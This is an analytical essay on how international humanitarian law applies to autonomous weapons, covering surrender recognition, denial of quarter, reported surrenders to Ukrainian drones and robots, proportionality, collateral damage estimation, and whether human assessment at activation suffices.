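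The duty to minimise incidental harm and the proportionality rule mention only civilians, so neither, as worded, requires a commander to choose the weapon more likely to spare a surrendering soldier. Critics therefore have to base their argument on the duty to verify targets and on Article 41 itself, which gives supporters of a ban one reason to want a new rule.

The comparison with artillery also holds only if the weapon strikes soon after launch. Gunners usually fire at a position that someone has located, and the shell lands soon afterwards. An autonomous weapon may search the trench for half an hour, during which some soldiers will be wounded and others may surrender.

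### When scale becomes a denial of quarter

Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. The ICRC thinks that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may break this rule in some circumstances, particularly when the weapons are used in swarms or otherwise at scale.

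The risk to people who are surrendering or helpless grows with the number of strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up one in twenty of the people who match a target profile. A weapon with a single warhead will probably not hit any of them, but a commander who authorises 200 strikes should expect ten to hit such people. Their share is also likely to rise during the attack, because each wave of strikes leaves behind wounded soldiers who still match the profile.

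Using a weapon that recognises surrender poorly may amount to denying quarter, depending on how one reads the rule. Sparrow asks whether commanders must safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only refrain from deliberately denying it. A commander who wishes the weapon were better at recognising surrender does not intend to kill everyone. Nasu, whom the ICRC quotes, takes the stricter view that deploying such weapons would be contrary to the prohibition if they cannot identify and spare the victims of war.

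The treaty text gives each side some support. It covers more than orders, so a commander could break the rule without announcing that there will be no survivors. But the words "on this basis" suggest a policy of leaving no survivors, which is more than knowing that some surrendering soldiers will die. A single munition over a trench would probably not break the rule. Sending repeated waves until nothing in the trench matches the target profile, with nobody watching and no way to stop, comes much closer, because anyone still alive would be the next target.

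A cap on the number of strikes would preserve a real chance to surrender, as would a pause between waves during which people can come out and troops can receive them. Neither would help soldiers too badly wounded to move, unless someone looked for them before the next wave.

### Crews inside vehicles and ships

Restricting autonomous weapons to objects would keep them from targeting infantry, but tanks, ships and aircraft usually have people inside, who can also surrender. According to Sparrow, a tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing on top of the vehicle or standing next to it. Submariners use an underwater telephone, or they surface, fly a white flag and come out on deck or take to the boats. Warships use flags and lights. Sparrow finds no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender, although *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle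 of Distinction* says that an aircraft can do so by waggling its wings.

A weapon that identifies tanks by their heat or radar signature could easily strike one whose surrendered crew is sitting on the turret, and the tank may still be a military objective. Buchan accepts that surrendered soldiers may be incidental casualties of an attack on another lawful target if the harm is not excessive. That reasoning suits prisoners who are near an ammunition dump, but it is much less persuasive for people sitting on the object that the weapon is built to destroy. When a warship lowers its flag, everyone on board surrenders with it, so an attack on the ship is plainly an attack on its crew.

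Some target profiles avoid the problem because surrender changes what the sensor detects. The American CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo, attacked only submarines under water. Sparrow notes that this left very little risk of hitting one that had surrendered, since a surrendering submarine would normally surface. Radar operators can escape a simple radar-seeking missile by switching off their transmitter. The problem also doesn't arise when the target is an incoming missile, because nobody is aboard.

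Restricting weapons to attacking objects solves, for unmanned targets, the problem of recognizing people who must be spared, and reduces it for some crewed ones. A damaged submarine that cannot surface to surrender still matches the CAPTOR mine's target profile, and a tank's radar signature changes little when its crew opens the hatch to surrender.

### Surrendering to machines in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and ground robots many times. Whether these cases show that recognising surrender is a smaller problem than Sparrow feared depends partly on whether a human was watching.

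Under a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", which was running by late 2022, Russian soldiers could arrange to surrender by contacting a hotline or chatbot and going to an agreed meeting point. According to Articles of War, the soldier raises both hands when a small drone appears, and its operator moves it up and down in acknowledgement. The soldier then follows the drone to Ukrainian troops. The article argues that a soldier who does this has legally surrendered before any Ukrainian is physically present, whether or not the drone is armed, because the operator exercises the same kind of control as a lone infantryman sent to fetch a prisoner.

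In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered during an attack without infantry. According to the brigade's account, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), flying drones and explosive ground robots had struck the Russian fortifications, and the survivors gave up when another robot approached their ruined dugout. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) reports that aerial drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade credited its drone and robot operators, as Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reported, and infantry entered the position only after the surrender. A robot programmed to explode beside any soldier in that dugout would have killed these soldiers even as they surrendered,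 while staying within its limits.

In the most disputed case, in January 2026, three Russians took off their equipment and lay down in front of a Droid TW-7.62, a robot with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the machine autonomous. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes a surrender to a remotely piloted vehicle near Lyman that month. Both descriptions may be partly right, because software can pick out a possible target while a person steers the robot and decides whether to shoot. Futurism's *Sir Render* reports that the robot uses AI to identify targets, but also that a separate drone appeared to be pointed at the soldiers. The video released by the manufacturer, DevDroid, does not establish that the robot recognised the surrender.

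An analyst told Defense One that ground robots generally need constant attention from their operators because they still navigate poorly by themselves. According to Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026), one Ukrainian maker of combat robots admitted that it had not expected Russians to surrender to its vehicles, so it seems not to have designed them with surrender in mind.

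Later cases follow the same pattern. In July 2026, three soldiers near Pokrovsk surrendered to a piloted drone with a loudspeaker and followed it to Ukrainian positions after a two-day operation, as 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reported. In the autumn, Ukraine announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in an offensive in which it also dropped ground robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. According to Kottasová and Vlasova's *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (2026), people in distant command centres controlled the robots, and video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian account.

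In all the cases with enough detail to judge, people were steering a machine or watching the scene. These cases show that soldiers can surrender to a remote weapon when a person can see them and hold fire, but they are not evidence that a weapon confined to an area, a time window and a target profile would spare the same soldiers. Nearly all the accounts also come from Ukrainian units or manufacturers, who have good reason to publish successes. An attempted surrender that an operator missed would be much less likely to appear.

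### Should anti-personnel systems be banned?

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. A ban on such attacks would mean commanders don't have to predict whether each person who later matches the target profile will be a lawful target at that moment, which they can seldom do well.

Its working paper of August 2026 adds two reasons that would still apply if the weapons became better at recognising surrender. Police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire or modify them.

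Opponents answer that distinction regulates how people use weapons, and that a risky use does not make the weapon itself unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that the principle cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. Human soldiers also kill people who are trying to surrender, sometimes through negligence, so Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL.

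This comparison is fair, but it does not yet favour the weapons discussed here. A weapon that detects only body heat and rifles cannot recognise surrender, so it fails even the lowest of Sparrow's standards. A machine could compare well only if its software recognised surrender and helplessness well enough, or if a person were watching.

A better objection is that a ban would exclude some lawful uses. For example, a weapon might respond only to gunfire. People who are shooting have not surrendered, so this target profile would avoid much of the problem, as CAPTOR's did at sea. But the weapon would still have to strike before the shooters could drop their guns, and it could hit a civilian firing in self-defence. It is also unclear whether the ICRC's proposed ban would cover such a weapon, because the wording refers to people as the trigger and does not mention gunfire.

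The case for banning weapons that rely on limits alone is stronger than the case against. A ban would rule out few lawful uses, and in most of them an armed force with a working video link could put a person in charge of each strike. Jamming weakens this argument because it can cut that link, and an army facing heavy jamming would lose a real military advantage under a ban. If machines could reliably recognise surrender and incapacity, a ban would rule out more lawful uses, and its supporters would have to rely mainly on arguments about ethics, policing and the spread of the weapons.

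## Can proportionality be judged before anyone knows what will be struck?

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow weapons that attack vehicles, radars and ships, and civilians may be close to any of these targets. Once an attacker has verified that a target is lawful, the proportionality rule requires them to judge whether the expected harm to those civilians is too great. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment without knowing which vehicle the weapon will strike, where the vehicle will be or what it will be doing.

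### The two sides of the comparison

Proportionality depends on whether the harm an attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, not on how many people actually die. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher describe an attacker who reasonably expects five deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

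Harm includes indirect effects that the attacker can reasonably foresee. For instance, a strike may cut a power cable and stop a hospital's ventilators. The ICRC requires a causal link between the attack and such effects but sets no limit on how far away or how much later they occur. An operating area restricts where the weapon strikes, but the harm can spread well beyond it.

The advantage must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. It also changes as the war develops. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. The attack early in the conflict offers more advantage than the later one, when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat.

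There is no agreed measure of "excessive" civilian harm. According to Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, experts convened by the ICRC in 2016 to clarify the rule made little progress. The ICRC has suggested that extensive civilian losses are always excessive, but critics say this misreads the treaty. Lawyers do broadly agree that a greater military advantage can justify more harm, and most of the argument below relies only on that point.

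Commentators also disagree about whether keeping one's own troops safe counts as a military advantage. Some would count it, but Schmitt and Thurnher think it matters only when deciding which precautions are feasible. If it counted, every strike by an unmanned weapon would have some military advantage, however worthless the target, and the strikes that cause most concern would be easier to justify.

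### One vehicle in four situations

Suppose a commander activates a loitering munition over four square kilometres of farmland for one hour. It may strike only one model of infantry fighting vehicle, which is a military objective by nature, and its sensor recognises that model perfectly. Enemy vehicles of this type are advancing to attack a position held by sixty soldiers. Others may have broken down, and the enemy would need about two weeks to recover and repair one.

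A village clinic stands beside the road. The commander expects that a strike next to the clinic would kill two civilians and destroy its generator, leaving patients without treatment for several days. A strike in open ground would harm no civilians.

| Vehicle | Place | Expected civilian harm | Military advantage | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Open ground | None | High, because it weakens an imminent assault | Proportionate |
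| Advancing | Beside the clinic | Two deaths and the loss of the generator | High, for the same reason | Arguably proportionate |
| Disabled | Open ground | None | Slight, because it only prevents a later repair | Proportionate |
| Disabled | Beside the clinic | Two deaths and the loss of the generator | Slight, for the same reason | Excessive |

All four strikes are within the weapon's limits, and the sensor would register the same match each time. Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether striking the advancing vehicle beside the clinic would be proportionate. An operator who could see the vehicle might wait half a minute for it to pass the clinic, and the duty to take precautions might require that, but the munition would strike as soon as it found a match.

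The commander can use limits to reduce the harm. A smaller area might exclude the clinic, and a smaller warhead might spare its generator. But these limits control the harm only loosely, because civilians move and a survey of where they are soon goes out of date.

Limits have much less effect on the military advantage. A list of target types excludes objects with no military role, but it does not set a useful minimum value for the objects that remain. Fighting vehicles of the same model may be leading an assault, out of fuel or driving away from the front. Their value depends on the enemy's plans and the state of the battle, neither of which shows in a heat or radar signature.

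A well-chosen time window helps a little. If the commander expects an assault at dawn and activates the weapon only then, more of the matching vehicles will probably be taking part in it. A cap on the number of strikes can also help, because the remaining vehicles may matter less once the assault has failed. Neither limit would prevent the munition from finding the broken-down vehicle first.

### A casualty ceiling set before launch

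Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a person could decide in advance how much civilian harm would generally be acceptable for destroying a tank, and program the weapon not to attack if the expected harm exceeded that limit. They argue that the limit need not be precise, because the law requires a reasonable judgement made in good faith. In a high-intensity war, they think it would generally be reasonable to set the limit for an enemy tank at one civilian.

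No fixed ceiling gives the right result in all four situations. The two strikes beside the clinic would cause the same harm, so a ceiling must either permit both or forbid both. If the commander sets it at two deaths, the weapon is allowed to destroy the disabled vehicle, even though that would be excessive. If the commander sets it at one, the weapon must also spare the advancing vehicle, even though striking it may be proportionate.

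Even a ceiling of one civilian death would permit some excessive strikes. If a farmer were working next to the disabled vehicle in open ground, the weapon could kill the farmer to prevent the vehicle from being repaired two weeks later. To rule out excessive strikes on the least valuable vehicle, the ceiling would have to be zero or close to it.

Schmitt and Thurnher recognise that military advantage depends on context, and that destroying a tank far from the front is worth less than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops. They therefore want the ceiling on civilian harm to be either very conservative or adjustable. If the fighting is not intense enough for destroying a tank to justify any civilian deaths, they say, the commander should not use a weapon whose ceiling is fixed above zero.

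That advice deals with changes in the war as a whole, but the vehicles in the example differ within a single hour. An operator who learned that the assault had collapsed could lower the ceiling remotely. But to distinguish the disabled vehicle from the advancing ones, the operator would need to know about that vehicle and have a working link to the weapon, and would then be close to judging the individual strike.

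Schmitt and Thurnher also object that critics demand more of machines than of people, who make hasty decisions in confusing situations. This is a good reason not to insist on perfection, but setting one ceiling for all vehicles is different from a pilot's mistake about a particular vehicle. The commander who sets the ceiling knows beforehand that it ignores whether a vehicle is taking part in an assault or has broken down.

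### What collateral damage estimation does

A ceiling is useful only if someone or something can estimate the harm from each strike. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that armed forces already have a procedure for this, called collateral damage estimation, and see no reason why a weapon could not perform a similar calculation. Because the procedure uses preset thresholds, it might seem to show that a number can replace judgement.

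The American version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Analysts draw a danger radius around the target and look for civilian buildings and other protected objects inside it. If they find any, they repeat the check with more specific assumptions about the weapon and its fuse. For example, they may require the warhead to explode below ground so that the earth absorbs its fragments. If the danger remains after four levels of analysis, they estimate casualties at the fifth.

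The casualty estimate for each building is:

(affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people in greater danger and 0.25 for those in a building that only the outer half of the danger radius reaches. Suppose a bomb would affect 3,000 square feet of a workshop in that outer half, and the workshop holds four people per 1,000 square feet by day and one at night. The estimate is 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 casualties by day and 3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75 at night, which the analysts round up to one.

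The analysts then compare the estimate with the casualty cutoff in the rules of engagement. If the cutoff were two, the estimate for the daytime strike would exceed it, and the strike would normally need approval from a higher level of command. A commander might avoid needing that approval by attacking at night.

The cutoff therefore mainly determines who may approve the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves call the method a policy instrument and say that a commander must still judge proportionality. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list five questions to answer before an attack. The last includes whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, which a commander cannot answer just by checking that a number is below the cutoff.

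Suppose the cutoff in the clinic example were five. An estimate of two deaths would leave the decision with a local commander, who would still have to weigh those deaths against the value of that particular disabled vehicle and refuse to strike. An autonomous weapon with a ceiling of five would strike the vehicle without anyone making that comparison.

The method also begins with a target, and an analyst must confirm that someone has positively identified it before the process can continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The user of an autonomous weapon has only a class of possible targets at activation, and so has no single point around which to draw the radius.

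The estimate omits people walking or driving past whose presence nobody could predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition inside the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimates "perishable" and warn commanders not to treat them as exact. The 2009 edition of their instruction allowed analysts to use imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Such imagery may still show where the buildings are, but it cannot show who will be outside them when the weapon strikes.

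Who makes the estimate also matters. Trained and certified analysts normally make it in an operations centre, but aircrew or observers on the ground may make a quicker one when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the quicker estimate as a degraded form of the method that can increase the risk. Either group can ask for newer images or tell the commander which assumptions are weak.

The institutions that use the method do not present it as a substitute for the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say nobody should treat it as evidence of state practice in customary law. The French joint doctrine centre CICDE (2014) describes its own version as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, after using such values in Iraq and Syria.

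Collateral damage estimation supports half of Schmitt and Thurnher's argument, because it shows that people can estimate much of the harm systematically before an attack. In the American procedure for moving targets, analysts may measure the danger radius outwards from civilian buildings along a possible route to mark where a strike would put those buildings at risk. A commander could exclude the same places from an autonomous weapon's operating area.

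Military advantage is much harder to standardise than civilian harm. Vestner describes a computational model that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and to forms of military advantage such as gaining ground, disrupting the enemy and preserving one's own forces. Vestner expects AI to push the law towards such numbers. Such a model could make commanders' reasoning more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the weights. In the clinic example, that person would also need to know whether the vehicle was advancing or had broken down.

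### A rule for the worst case

Under a more conservative rule, the user does not need to know which vehicle the weapon will find. They compare the greatest harm they could reasonably expect any permitted strike to cause with the least military advantage any such strike could offer, and activate the weapon only if the harm would not be excessive in relation to the advantage.

The rule works because no foreseeable strike would do more harm or bring less advantage than the user has assumed. If two injuries are acceptable for destroying the least valuable vehicle, one injury is acceptable for destroying a more valuable one. The user has to judge only the worst case, and can do so without a common unit for lives and military gains. The rule also depends on every vehicle offering some definite military advantage, since a vehicle that offered none would not be a lawful target.

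In the example, the greatest harm is two deaths and the loss of the clinic's generator, while the least advantage is preventing a repair. The harm is excessive, so the commander must not activate the munition over the whole area. If the commander redraws the boundary so that no strike can affect the clinic or anything it depends on, the expected harm falls to zero and using the munition is proportionate. It may then destroy even the disabled vehicle, provided that vehicle is in open ground.

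This restriction would also prevent the munition from attacking an advancing vehicle beside the clinic, although the law might permit that attack. The commander could cover that stretch of road with a weapon whose operator decides on each strike.

The rule can also be stricter than the law because the greatest harm and the least advantage may come from different strikes. Suppose the commander knows that the only disabled vehicle is two kilometres from the clinic. Each strike might then be proportionate on its own facts, yet the weapon would fail the worst-case test for the whole area. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate, but not that users compare the harm from one strike with the advantage of another. A commander with good information can therefore divide the area and judge each part separately. The worst-case rule is most useful to a commander who lacks that information.

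Following the rule will usually lead commanders to use autonomous weapons away from civilians. They can reduce the greatest possible harm by choosing a different place or a smaller warhead, but they can do little to increase the least possible advantage. If one of the permitted vehicles might be nearly worthless as a target, almost any serious harm to civilians would be excessive. This result is consistent with the ICRC's proposal to restrict these weapons to places without civilians. The ICRC considers cities particularly difficult because damage to infrastructure there can have many indirect effects.

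Some weapons could pass the test with civilians nearby because every target they strike offers a large military advantage. For example, a ship's defensive gun may respond only to missiles flying towards the ship. Each interception may save the ship and its crew, so even the smallest advantage expected from a strike is large and could justify some risk to civilians from falling debris. Unlike a fighting vehicle's outline, the missile's path also shows that it is taking part in an attack.

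This exception also helps in assessing an older, more sceptical argument from Wagner (2012). *Autonomy in the Battlespace* concluded that distinction and proportionality would allow autonomous weapons only in the rarest circumstances, and that this would make them useless. Wagner was writing about future weapons that would choose their own targets, and put sentry guns and similar systems in a separate category. For a weapon that searches for ground vehicles among civilians, the worst-case rule leads to much the same legal conclusion. But a weapon that is lawful only at sea, in empty country or against incoming missiles can still be very useful to armed forces that fight in those conditions.

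### One attack or many

The worst-case rule treats each strike separately, but some governments assess military advantage more broadly. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom have said that the relevant advantage is that anticipated from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. The ICRC also cites the American law of war manual on this point.

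A good reason for this view is that a raid on a beach where nobody plans to land may achieve nothing by itself but can draw defenders away from the real landing. Anyone who assessed the raid without considering the landing would miss the raid's purpose.

The ICRC accepts that related strikes can form one attack, but insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. An autonomous weapon's strikes may count as one attack if, for example, they are meant to destroy a single objective with several parts. If the strikes are unrelated, the user must consider the advantage from each one separately.

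Its example is a larger air operation in which loitering weapons attack the radars of an enemy air-defence network. Suppose the network has six radars with overlapping coverage. Destroying one would achieve little because the other five can cover the gap, but destroying all six would let aircraft pass safely. The ICRC would allow a commander assessing the expected strike on any one radar to count that strike's contribution to disabling the network.

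According to the ICRC, the commander must still assess the proportionality of each of the six expected strikes separately, though the wider operation affects how much advantage each one offers. If one radar stands beside a block of flats, the commander has to judge whether destroying it would help open the route enough to justify the expected harm to the people living there.

The commander must also make sure that the weapons' limits match the operation. A coastal radar that tracks ships might emit a similar signal without being part of the air-defence network. Destroying it would not help the aircraft, so their mission could not justify the harm. The time window must match too, because if the weapons keep searching after the last aircraft has returned, a later strike may contribute nothing to the operation that was supposed to justify it.

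If the attack as a whole is defined broadly, an unlawful strike can look proportionate because it is averaged with lawful ones. Suppose a headquarters sends ten munitions over the farmland in one month. Nine destroy advancing vehicles in open ground and harm no civilians. The tenth destroys the disabled vehicle beside the clinic and kills two people. The average of 0.2 deaths per vehicle looks acceptable when nine of the vehicles were taking part in assaults, but those nine strikes did not make the tenth more valuable. The tenth strike was unlawful if its user should have foreseen it.

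A commander can average in the same way before a single launch. Suppose the commander thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the munition will strike the disabled vehicle beside the clinic, and otherwise expects it to destroy an advancing vehicle in open ground. The statistical expectation is again 0.2 deaths, and the average military advantage is high. The commander could argue that harm that "may be expected" legally means only this average number of deaths.

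Attackers have to allow for chance. A gunner deciding whether to fire weighs the risk that the shell will land wide against the value of one known target. The commander in this example is averaging across different possible targets, and already knows that striking one of them would be excessive. By averaging, the commander offsets the deaths beside the clinic with the value of the advancing vehicles, even though the munition that caused those deaths would not have hit an advancing vehicle.

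The ICRC's test rules this out because it covers every reasonably foreseeable strike. A one-in-ten chance of striking a vehicle beside a known clinic is foreseeable, and the commander can remove that risk by moving the boundary. The test probably doesn't cover the very small chance that someone has opened a clinic in a barn since the morning's survey.

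## Is a lawful decision to activate the weapon enough?

A commander can assess every foreseeable strike before activating the weapon and still be wrong an hour later if a convoy of refugees changes its route. Whether the commander has done everything the law requires depends on how much of the legal assessment must be made after activation. Israel, Singapore and the United States argue that people can do most or all of it beforehand. The ICRC wants a more demanding assessment beforehand, and wants people to be able to stop the weapon where feasible. Some legal scholars think nobody can complete the assessment before the weapon has found a target.

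### The case for relying on activation

According to the United Nations transcript of the CCW expert group's September 2026 session, Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. None of this requires continuous supervision. Israel also objected to a draft sentence under which people had to "determine" that a use would comply with IHL, because it might require a human determination for each use. It wanted the text to specify the legal result and let states choose how to reach it.

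On this view, setting the limits already involves human judgement. Engineers decide which radar signals the weapon will recognise, planners choose an area where they expect only military radars, and a commander decides whether conditions justify a launch. Together they decide what the weapon may hit, even if nobody knows which radar it will find.

American policy rests on a similar idea. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the appropriate level can vary even between functions of the same weapon. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good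 faith human judgement and care" instead.

In September the American delegation said that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It would require people to monitor the weapon, or to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, only "to the extent feasible". If nobody can intervene after launch, a good-faith assessment and steps to limit the harm could therefore be enough.

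Singapore argued that under IHL, people assess a weapon's effects in advance, based on its normal, intended or expected use, and need not predict them perfectly. It also argued that constant human control would contradict the notion of autonomy. Singapore is right about prediction, because under IHL the users of every other weapon are judged by what they could reasonably expect. But few of its opponents wanted constant control. Sri Lanka did call for real-time control, while Norway and Pakistan supported wording stating that constant direct control was unnecessary.

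Some scholars also argue that the wording of Article 57, which contains the duties of precaution, requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites several of them. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a human, rather than software, complete the steps of targeting. William Boothby thinks the passive wording leaves open who or what takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

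This argument does not show that activation is enough. If the weapon has to finish the analysis, the commander did not finish it at activation, and the result depends on how well the weapon does the rest. Sassòli's condition is also hard to meet. A commander can set a weapon to strike only vehicles that carry soldiers, but a heat sensor will not show who is inside.

### When the attack begins

Suppose a commander activates a loitering munition at 14:00. Its sensors detect a vehicle of the specified type at 14:25, and it selects that vehicle at 14:26 and strikes it at 14:27.

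The ICRC treats activation as the start of an attack. On that view, this attack began at 14:00, and people had to complete their legal assessments by then. Even if the munition struck several vehicles in turn, all of those attacks would have begun at 14:00.

Others, including Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, argue that an attack starts later, when the weapon releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the dispute over autonomous weapons to different ideas of how much a single attack covers. On the narrowest view, every firing is a separate attack, and Kwik says this view would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

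When the attack starts matters less if the commander learns something new. Suppose a scout reports at 14:10 that a school bus has entered the area. If the attack has begun, the commander must try to cancel or suspend it. If it has not, the commander is still planning it and must not launch an attack that now looks unlawful. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies either way, because it covers all military operations.

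When the attack begins matters more if nobody learns anything, because on the view that it begins later, the rules on attacks might start to apply only when no person is deciding anything. The wording of Article 57 helps to close this gap, since attackers must refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. The commander has decided to launch the attack by 14:00, regardless of when it begins.

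The ICRC holds that the duty to cancel or suspend continues during the attack. This duty applies even to a commander who has properly assessed every possible strike before activation and so has little left to assess. A commander can therefore activate a weapon lawfully and break the law ten minutes later by ignoring the scout.

### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, disagrees with the ICRC about timing. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, and Sari argues that nobody can complete this verification until there is an actual object to verify. His argument also counts against relying on the activation decision alone.

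The argument starts from how NATO forces choose targets. In a planned operation, staff collect intelligence about a possible target, check its quality and decide whether the target is lawful, and a commander approves a prioritised list. Before striking a listed target, a crew must still make a positive identification, which means establishing with reasonable certainty that the object it is about to attack is a valid military objective. When a target appears unexpectedly, forces carry out the same tasks in quick succession, often in a single command cell.

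Sari finds four components in this process. Suppose analysts suspect that a vehicle in a wood is a rocket launcher. In *information gathering*, they collect images and intercepted signals. In *reliability assessment*, they ask whether the images are recent and whether the enemy might have planted a decoy. In *legal characterisation*, they decide whether the facts make the vehicle a military objective that they may attack. Finally, in *individuation*, someone confirms that the vehicle about to be struck is the one the analysts examined.

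The treaty expressly mentions only legal characterisation. Sari derives the other components from the ordinary meaning of "verify", from drafts going back to 1958 and from military manuals. Most importantly, Sari claims that the duty to verify concerns the particular object, not its category. Being certain that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry.

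International judges have taken a similar approach. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeals judges rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but the Milošević ruling counts against a commander whose only defence is that the weapon stayed inside a military zone.

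Attackers also have to keep their verification of a target up to date. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved away. The Danish and Norwegian manuals specify that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify it.

Sari concludes from these points that a commander cannot fully verify a searching weapon's target when activating it. The commander can decide that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, but there is not yet a particular launcher to confirm, so the weapon has to confirm the target itself.

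This is a problem for anyone who thinks that machines may never make legal assessments. If humans must complete verification, and cannot do so before the weapon has found its target, no weapon that chooses its own target could be lawful. The ICRC does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful, but insists that people cannot delegate the determination of lawfulness. Sari thinks these positions are incompatible and accepts instead that a machine may carry out part of the duty to verify targets.

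The dilemma is less severe when the possible targets form a closed group. Suppose reconnaissance this morning found six enemy bombers on a fenced airfield, with nothing else there that could match the target profile. The commander has gathered information about all six and judged each a lawful target, so it does not matter which the weapon strikes. The weapon only has to recognise one of the six, much as a missile's seeker recognises the ship it was fired at. In this case, the commander can realistically meet the ICRC's requirement to assess every possible strike.

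Sari's argument is much stronger for an open group, such as any launcher that drives through a valley during the next hour. Limits on area, time and target type can turn an open group into a closed one, but only if someone has checked what is inside the area and can be confident that nothing else will enter.

Israel or the United States could also accept Sari's four components and reply that incomplete verification is not necessarily a breach. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that a target was military, because some thought this unrealistic. Instead, they required attackers to do everything feasible to verify this. States differ on how much doubt may remain. Britain presumes civilian status only when there is "substantial doubt", Norway requires that the target is more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain require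 reasonable certainty. The United States requires a belief held in good faith, which excludes speculation. A commander may therefore launch a weapon before anyone has identified the exact target, if no better check is feasible and the expected doubt about each possible target is low enough.

### A radar hunter and a weapon with a wider search

Sari applies the four components to two configurations based on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition that flies to a set area and listens for radar. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems and dives on the radar if it finds a match. According to its manufacturer, it automatically breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

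The other configuration is partly hypothetical. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software that recognises targets. Normally, someone assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. Sari imagines a weapon of this kind searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It ranks the objects it finds, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen target until impact.

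| Component | Harpy | Wider search based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The weapon listens for radar signals in its area | The weapon searches with a camera and detects possible targets |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares signals with its library | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares images with learned features |
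| Legal characterisation | People approve hostile air-defence radars as a category | People approve several categories and the rules for ranking them |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms an emitter and dives at once | The weapon chooses an object and keeps track of it until impact |

In Sari's view, the Harpy does only a modest share of the verification. The signal it detects also defines the category of target, so the weapon applies the operator's classification fairly directly. The second weapon relies on features that only tend to go with the category, such as the outline of a gun on tracks. It also has to avoid losing its target or confusing it with another between detection and impact. If its software could change its own target profiles, it would begin to alter the legal classification that people had approved.

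The human operators probably do less of the legal characterisation than this division suggests. They can decide beforehand that self-propelled guns are generally lawful targets, but the particular gun the weapon finds may be a wreck. The Harpy largely avoids this problem because a radar must be working to transmit. The camera-guided weapon does not, so its operators may leave some of the legal characterisation unfinished, along with the individuation.

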